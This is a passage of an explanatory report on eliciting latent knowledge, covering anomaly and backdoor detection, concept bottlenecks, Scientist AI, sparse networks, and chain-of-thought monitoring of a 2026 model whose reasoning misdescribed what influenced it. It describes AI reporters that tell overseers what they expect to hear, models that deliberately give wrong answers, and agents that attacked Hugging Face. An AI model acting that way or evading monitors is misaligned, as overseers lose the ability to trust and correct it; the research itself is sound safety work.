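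A proof that the worst case is unsolvable would have to use a particular kind of mismatch. A predictor with no information about the diamond would not count as a failure. If the mismatch were mild, a feasible training method might find the right translation. The best candidate for a proof is a predictor that clearly uses information about the diamond, but in a form that no feasible training method could reliably translate.

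Friedl and colleagues suggest extending their diagrams to agents with different models of the world. A theorem about such agents would be more directly relevant to ontology mismatch, especially if it also accounted for limits on the observations and computation available in training.

### Looking inside the predictor

One way around Theorem 5.2 is to give feedback on what the agent believes as well as what it says. If researchers could read the agent's beliefs, they could reward answers that match those beliefs, even without knowing the truth themselves. Friedl and colleagues recommend experiments that use interpretability methods for this.

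A mismatch makes this approach much harder. If the predictor used the same variables as humans, researchers would need to find the node for the diamond and check that the reporter uses it. With a mismatch, they must first work out which combination of internal variables represents the diamond, which is the ontology identification problem again. Looking inside the predictor therefore avoids the theorem's assumptions, but researchers still need a way to translate its variables into human concepts.

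Alternatively, training may already favour honest reporters. Indifference depends on what developers know, so a better understanding of gradient descent could show that a strategy was never indifferent. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter trained only on easy questions would answer harder ones honestly, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening.

The Alignment Research Center proposed testing similar ideas in a small grid world. A diamond rests on a pressure plate in view of two cameras that detect only colour. A robot can push rocks of various colours and weights around the grid, and after 200 steps a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. Researchers would train a model to predict the sensor readings, then try to distinguish cases where the diamond stayed in place from cases where lookalike objects produced the same readings.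 ARC expected simple training to work here, because it saw little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn than the direct translator.

Success in the grid world would be encouraging about ordinary training but would provide little evidence about the worst case. People's understanding of coloured blocks on a grid is close to the true state of the grid, so the translator has little to translate. A worst-case solution would need training to favour honesty even when the translator was far more complicated than the human simulator.

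### Giving up translation

Mechanistic anomaly detection, described earlier, tries to do without a translator by asking only whether a safe-looking forecast arises for the usual reason. In the general version, *g*(*x*) is some number computed from the model's output on input *x*, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. For a new input *x*\*, researchers ask how much of the difference

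*g*(*x*\*) − average of *g* over the training inputs

comes from the same causes that make *g* vary in training. This differs from looking for unusual inputs. The model might process a strange video in its usual way, or respond to an ordinary one through a mechanism it never used in training.

The approach avoids Theorem 5.2 because researchers don't have to distinguish an honest reporter from an evaluation simulator. If the diamond was present whenever it appeared safe in training, a human simulator's "yes" is acceptable as long as the forecast arises for the same reason as in training. The check can detect that something unusual has happened but not where the diamond has gone, so it solves a narrower problem than ELK.

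It also makes unfamiliar concepts less of an obstacle, since nobody has to understand the explanation or connect it to the word "diamond". But a program still has to find the explanation among the predictor's variables. ARC doesn't expect to prove that a predictor's weights lead it to forecast a stable diamond, and is looking for a weaker kind of explanation that new information could overturn. In 2022, it said that finding such explanations seemed quite difficult and that there was a good chance no plan could do it.

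ARC proposed backdoor detection as a clean test. An attacker trains a model to behave normally on ordinary inputs but produce very large numbers on inputs with a hidden trigger. Given an input that produced a large number, the defender's detector has to determine whether the trigger was responsible. The test is harder if the defender must choose the detector before the attacker designs the trigger. ARC said it would become noticeably more confident that mechanisms can be told apart if defenders reliably won that version.

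A more natural test uses two reasons a language model might write a story character who answers a factual question wrongly. The model may lack the answer, or it may have the answer but predict that the character doesn't know it. The second case resembles a predictor that contains the information that the diamond is gone but predicts that the owner will call it safe.

The 2025 experiments mentioned earlier, reported in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors based on models' internal features. Some distinguished normal from anomalous cases very well on certain tasks, but none worked well in all the experiments. This is some evidence that the approach can be useful, but it falls far short of a worst-case guarantee. The detectors also looked for statistical differences in internal features, whereas ARC's plan depends on explaining how the model produces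 its output.

ARC has also studied a simpler version in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer. Researchers train a faster model to do the same tasks, then look for cases where it deliberately gives a different answer. They can't run the slow model to check, so they would need to find the parts of the fast model that already determine the trusted answer.

In chess, for example, a mismatch could defeat this plan. The slow model might search every possible continuation to the end of the game, while the fast one recognises promising positions. They would often choose the same move, but the fast model's variables might not correspond to any steps in the exhaustive search. Knowing exactly what counts as the right answer would then barely help researchers explain why the models usually agree, or detect when the fast model deliberately plays a bad move.

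Unusual but harmless events are another difficulty, which ARC has considered handling by testing how fragile a plan is. If a plan tampers with two cameras, removing half its actions might leave one camera showing the diamond and the other showing an empty pedestal. If the plan actually protects the diamond, removing half its actions might let a thief take it, but both cameras would still show the same thing. Researchers could therefore reject plans whose partial versions produce contradictory footage, without having to translate "diamond" into the predictor's variables.

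Checking every partial version would be impractical, since a plan with 40 actions has about a trillion of them, though a targeted search might need far fewer. The test has a more serious problem when it is the thief who tampers with the cameras. An honest plan would defend both cameras, but removing half its actions could leave one defended and the other showing a fake picture, and the test would then reject the honest plan. ARC acknowledged this weakness but had no solution.

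## What does it cost to keep a world model in human terms?

Researchers wouldn't need to translate a predictor's variables if they built it to use human concepts from the start. Alex Turner's contest entry partly did this by making the predictor pass its state through a simulated person. Other designs constrain more of the model, which raises the questions of how much ability it loses and whether its variables match their labels.

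### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model forces every prediction through a list of concepts that people have chosen and labelled. In the notation of *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), one network, *g*, turns an input *x* into scores for *k* concepts, and a second, *f*, predicts the answer from those scores alone:

ĉ = *g*(*x*), ŷ = *f*(ĉ).

For the SmartVault, the input could be a clip of footage, and the answer could be whether the diamond will still be there in an hour. The concepts might include "the door is open" and "a hand is near the lens". A person can read the score for each concept, correct one and see how the answer changes.

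*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the two networks, which Koh and colleagues set out in 2020. Researchers can train them independently, giving the second network the true concept labels. They can train the first network and then train the second on the first's predicted scores. Or they can train both together to minimise a weighted sum of the concept and answer errors.

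A strict bottleneck loses any information the concepts leave out. Suppose 100 clips have exactly the same concept labels, and the diamond stays put in 70 of them. A model given only the labels can do no better than answer "safe" every time and be right about 70 clips, even if the raw footage would show the right answer for all 100. The loss depends on the list of concepts, so no single figure describes it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) similarly argues that the chosen concepts always limit attempts to improve the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

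In practice, these models sometimes do better than the true concepts should allow. The scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, which leaves room for other information. The first network might score "the door is open" at 0.03 when the diamond is safe and 0.04 when a thief is about to take it. A person would read both scores as "closed", but the second network can use the difference to get all 100 clips right. Researchers call this leakage, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as

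leakage = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0),

which is 30 percentage points in this example.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of leakage in which a model that has to label someone as male encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Leakage can occur even when the concepts have nothing to do with the answer, and it is easy to miss because it doesn't lower accuracy. One test for it ranks the concepts by how closely their true labels correlate with the answer. It then trains one simple classifier on the true labels of the least relevant concepts and another on the model's scores for them. If the scores predict the answer better than the labels do, they contain information besides the concepts.

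Rounding each score to yes or no removes most of the hidden signal, but in the example it also lowers accuracy back to 70%. Leakage can also make human corrections harmful. When a person changes the door's score from 0.04 to 0, the score becomes more accurate, but the forecast may get worse because the correction erases the hidden signal. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) makes a case for leakage, and a more accurate classifier may well be worth a few impure concepts. That is a poor tradeoff for ELK, where the hidden signal could be the only sign of the theft.

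Leakage is a small, measurable version of two earlier problems: the variable called "diamond" changing its meaning, and ordinary answers carrying a code. Labelling a variable and training it to match the label on known cases doesn't stop the rest of the system from using it for something else.

### Hypotheses as statements

A fixed list of concepts is too narrow for a general predictor. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a more flexible design called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories made of statements about the world, with links showing which statements are causes of others. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over many theories:

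P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data).

A theory gets a high probability if it is short and predicts the data well. The inference machine is a neural network that would train on artificial cases drawn from the theories, so more computation should bring its answers closer to the correct average without more real data.

Bengio and colleagues argue that these theories will tend to be readable, because short causal explanations are what human scientists write. They also expect the amount of computation inference takes to influence which theories the system uses. Quantum mechanics applies to every molecule, but predicting a large molecule's behavior from its equations takes too much computation, so the system would rely on the approximations of chemistry, and on biology for anything larger. This is a reply to the worry that models will work at a lower level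 than people do, since limited computation favors variables larger than atoms. Those variables need not be the ones people use, though, because people's concepts also reflect what they can see and what they care about.

Unfamiliar concepts could enter through the theories. A statement may contain a complicated numerical formula, which a person can read without learning what it measures. The design also allows a theory to specify the parameters of another neural network, although Bengio and colleagues call this a last resort because such theories are long. They calculate that 10 extra bits of hidden instructions would make a theory's prior probability 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times lower. The same penalty could count against human concepts. If a strange formula were 10 bits shorter than a familiar explanation and predicted equally well, the system would favour the formula by the same factor.

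The inference machine is also opaque. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges where a splash will land by an intuition that nobody can put into words. Users could ask for increasingly detailed explanations, but these would often not give the network's full reason for an answer.

Scientist AI answers ELK by treating "someone wrote *X*" and "*X* is true" as different statements. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Bengio's research organisation LawZero, develops this into a rule for preparing the data. The rule is to record most sources as acts of communication, with their author and date, and to reserve plain factual statements for direct measurements, completed computations, proofs and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. A guard's log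 would become "the guard reported at nine that the diamond was in the vault". "The diamond is in the vault" and "someone fooled the guard" would both be hypotheses that might explain the report.

This separation removes an obvious reason to imitate people, since the system never learns to treat what people write as true. But it does not determine what the second statement means. In the vault example, every record may come from guards and cameras, so the system could use "the diamond is in the vault" to mean either that the diamond is there or that a careful observer would conclude it is. The LawZero paper acknowledges that the wording can't settle this. It requires the broader pattern of evidence to fix a statement's meaning, but it only lists requirements for preparing the data and gives no finished algorithm. The translation problem therefore moves from the reporter to the meaning of the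 statements. Friedl and colleagues say that their results on ELK also apply to Scientist AI.

Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that this approach could predict as well as a single large network, or better, while being much easier to interpret. They cite the success of human science and argue that separate causal mechanisms should generalise well, but their evidence doesn't include measurements of a working Scientist AI. The 2026 paper proves a bound on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, given certain assumptions. Its case for competitive accuracy rests on separate assumptions about meaning and engineering.

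### Models that people write or audit

Guaranteed-safe AI puts human concepts into a separate model of the world that people write or check. People also write a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier tries to prove that an AI's proposed action meets the specification in that model. The AI itself can be opaque, because nobody has to trust its reasoning.

Suppose engineers describe an electricity grid by its frequency, supply and demand. In their model, losing the largest power station lowers the frequency by at most 0.3 hertz. If a controller never lets the frequency fall below 49.9 hertz in normal operation, a verifier can prove that the frequency will stay above a limit of 49.5 hertz after such a loss. But if the engineers left out the fact that thousands of solar panels disconnect themselves at 49.7 hertz, the real grid may go dark even though the proof is valid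 for the model.

A model of the SmartVault written by people would likewise leave out the transistor effect. Searching over plans makes this omission more dangerous, because the search may select a plan that looks successful only because the model omits the effect. Researchers could let an AI write a more complete model for people to audit, but that would return them to imitative generalization, with a model that predicts well but may have no concept of a diamond.

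The best-known attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original aim in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business and safety-critical work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists Technical Area 2, the part devoted to a general-purpose workflow, as cancelled. In an interview published in November (ARIA, 2025), the programme's leader explained that a dedicated machine-learning team seemed much less valuable than before, because ordinary progress in frontier AI would soon provide many of the same capabilities. The leader added that, more likely than not, no team would have won the funding.

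Since May 2026, the programme has focused on expanding its tools and applying them to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also lists energy grids, supply chains and clinical trial design as possible demonstrations. ARIA said it made the change because AI had advanced faster than expected, so the change is not evidence that the approach failed. But it narrows what the programme can show about ontology mismatch, because software and grids already have variables that engineers agree on. A proof about them could be very useful and still reveal little about how to write down a condition like "nobody has manipulated the owner".

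### Networks with most connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the network itself simpler, without specifying which concepts it should use. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. They started with a full network and gradually removed more weights, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it difficult to spread one concept over many neurons.

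The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance collapsed, so the model depended on it.

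The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Any programmer would recognise these concepts, though nobody had supplied them as labels.

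Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake that nobody had seen is stronger evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a plausible label would be.

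Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of the same ability, both to train and to run. Better engineering could reduce some of this overhead, but they think sparse networks of this kind are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. Making a model wider with the same number of non-zero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability, but they struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

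Training for sparsity also doesn't guarantee human concepts, because a variable with few connections can still be one that people have no concept for. On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Some features carried information in how strongly they activated, so explaining when they were active left part of their role unexplained. The researchers acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

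A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines the surviving weights one at a time and reports that a substantial fraction can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The models it studied included Gao's coding network and one trained on simple stories, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to Python. But people wrote both the code and the stories, in language full of human categories.

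Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together, with linear maps called bridges that convert each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal from "double quotation mark" to "single" and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. This approach still relies on translation, but into a model whose variables researchers have a better chance of understanding.

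### Reasoning in words

Many current language models already do part of their work in human language. Before answering, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, and uses that text as input for the next steps. A person or another model can monitor the text. If a vault's planner writes "cover the lens, then remove the diamond", the monitor can read the plan without having to find the variable for the lens.

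A chain of thought is only partly legible, because the computation that produces each word still takes place in the activations. Claude added numbers using one method and then described the different method taught in school. A chain of thought can similarly omit or misdescribe a cause. It is most informative when the model can't do the task without writing the steps down.

Developers can also move the reasoning steps out of the text. A looped transformer passes activations through the same block of layers several times before it writes each word, whereas an ordinary transformer passes them through its layers once. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, reports that looped models have matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation. A developer who rules out looping could therefore need 2 to 10 times as much computation for the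 same result. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on a company's outputs, which gives developers a second commercial reason to adopt looping.

Reasoning in activations may still use human concepts. Using the Jacobian lens, researchers found "spider" inside Claude before the model had written the word, and a similar tool might read some of what passes through a loop. But anyone can read a chain of thought, while researchers would have to develop and test that tool for each new kind of model.

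OpenAI used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied to critics that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the method further.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged on the day of release that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. One model performed a task, and a second model, the monitor, tried to answer a question about what the first had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor could see only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything. Its score depended on both catching the behaviour and avoiding false alarms.

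Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter and less informative chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but it remained on a few tests. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of it. Although the reasoning was in fluent English, it would have given a monitor little evidence of the opinion's influence.

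Astra could also do many more tasks than earlier models without a chain of thought. The system card cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task it can manage this way, measured by how long the task takes a person, may have grown about tenfold. This matters more for ontology mismatch than the wording of any one chain, because more of the model's inference now happens internally, where people have to translate it.

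However, monitors that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. Astra was also more likely to respect safety restrictions in OpenAI's other tests. A less readable model may still behave better, but people have less evidence to check whether it does.

### Is legibility worth the price?

The costs of these designs come in different units, and some of them have never been measured.

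| Design | Cost | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Accuracy that the chosen concepts can't supply | Varies with the task and the list of concepts |
| Scientist AI | No loss of predictive power, according to Bengio and colleagues | An argument, without a measurement |
| World model that people write or audit | Expert labour, and actions that nobody can prove safe | No general figure |
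| Weight-sparse transformer | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for equal ability | Estimate from small models of Python code |
| Chain of thought without looping | A saving of 50% to 90% in computation | Press summary of studies of looped models |

Pessimists about legibility can point to the bottom half of the table. A company that needs 100 times as much computation as its rivals will lose its customers, and Christiano and colleagues would not count such a method as competitive. Even doubling the computation would be expensive, and Kahn reports that many businesses already complain about the price of the best models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports about Astra were true, its reasoning outside words breached one of the industry's few red lines. If companies will cross a red line for a saving of that size, they are unlikely to adopt a far more expensive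 design.

Some evidence points the other way. The sparse models matched dense ones in predicting Python code, although they needed far more compute, and both kinds of model made poor predictions on largely the same tokens. On orbits, the network with Newton's laws of motion built in succeeded where Vafa and colleagues' transformer failed. So human concepts can improve a model when they are the right ones for the task. But people had already worked out the physics of orbits, so this result gives little reason to expect the same on problems where a predictor is useful because nobody understands them.

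People could also use legible models only where legibility matters most. If a legible checker uses 1,000 times as much computation per action as the ordinary system but reviews only one action in 10,000, it adds 10% to the total computation. Scientist AI has a similar role as a guardrail, blocking an action or withholding an answer when the predicted risk of harm is too high. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on one narrow but important subject, such as deception, instead of on everything a frontier model does.

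This is the most practical version of the case for legibility, but the SmartVault example shows two weaknesses. Someone has to decide which actions to review, and the most dangerous plan may look too ordinary to select. The checker may also miss the danger in a plan it does review. If the plan depends on a transistor effect that only the large predictor represents, a smaller model that works entirely in human terms will approve it.

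Keeping a world model legible can be worth the cost to society even if it isn't worth it to the company that would pay. Suppose legibility costs an extra £1 billion and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000. Society gains if the catastrophe would do more than £10 trillion of damage. But a company worth £1 trillion can't lose more than its own value, so on a narrow financial calculation the same reduction is worth at most £100 million to it. Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle because the possible losses include human extinction and nobody knows how likely they are. That argument is much more persuasive to governments than to shareholders.

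Companies do accept some costs. OpenAI says it monitors all of Astra's external tool use for misaligned behaviour, at a "significant compute cost". Chains of thought helped investigators work out what happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the company has recently seen what it would lose without them. It says it won't let monitoring decline further past some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned, but the system card doesn't give the limit.

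A shared standard would reduce the competitive disadvantage, because every developer would face the same constraints. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on one, with careful technical specifications. A ban on looped transformers might not be enough. OpenAI is quite confident that its architecture changes don't explain why Astra has become better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. It found that this ability increased along with the ability to work without writing. Outsiders can't yet check that explanation. If it is correct, ordinary models will also write down less of their reasoning as they improve, and a useful standard would have to specify how much a monitor must be able to detect.
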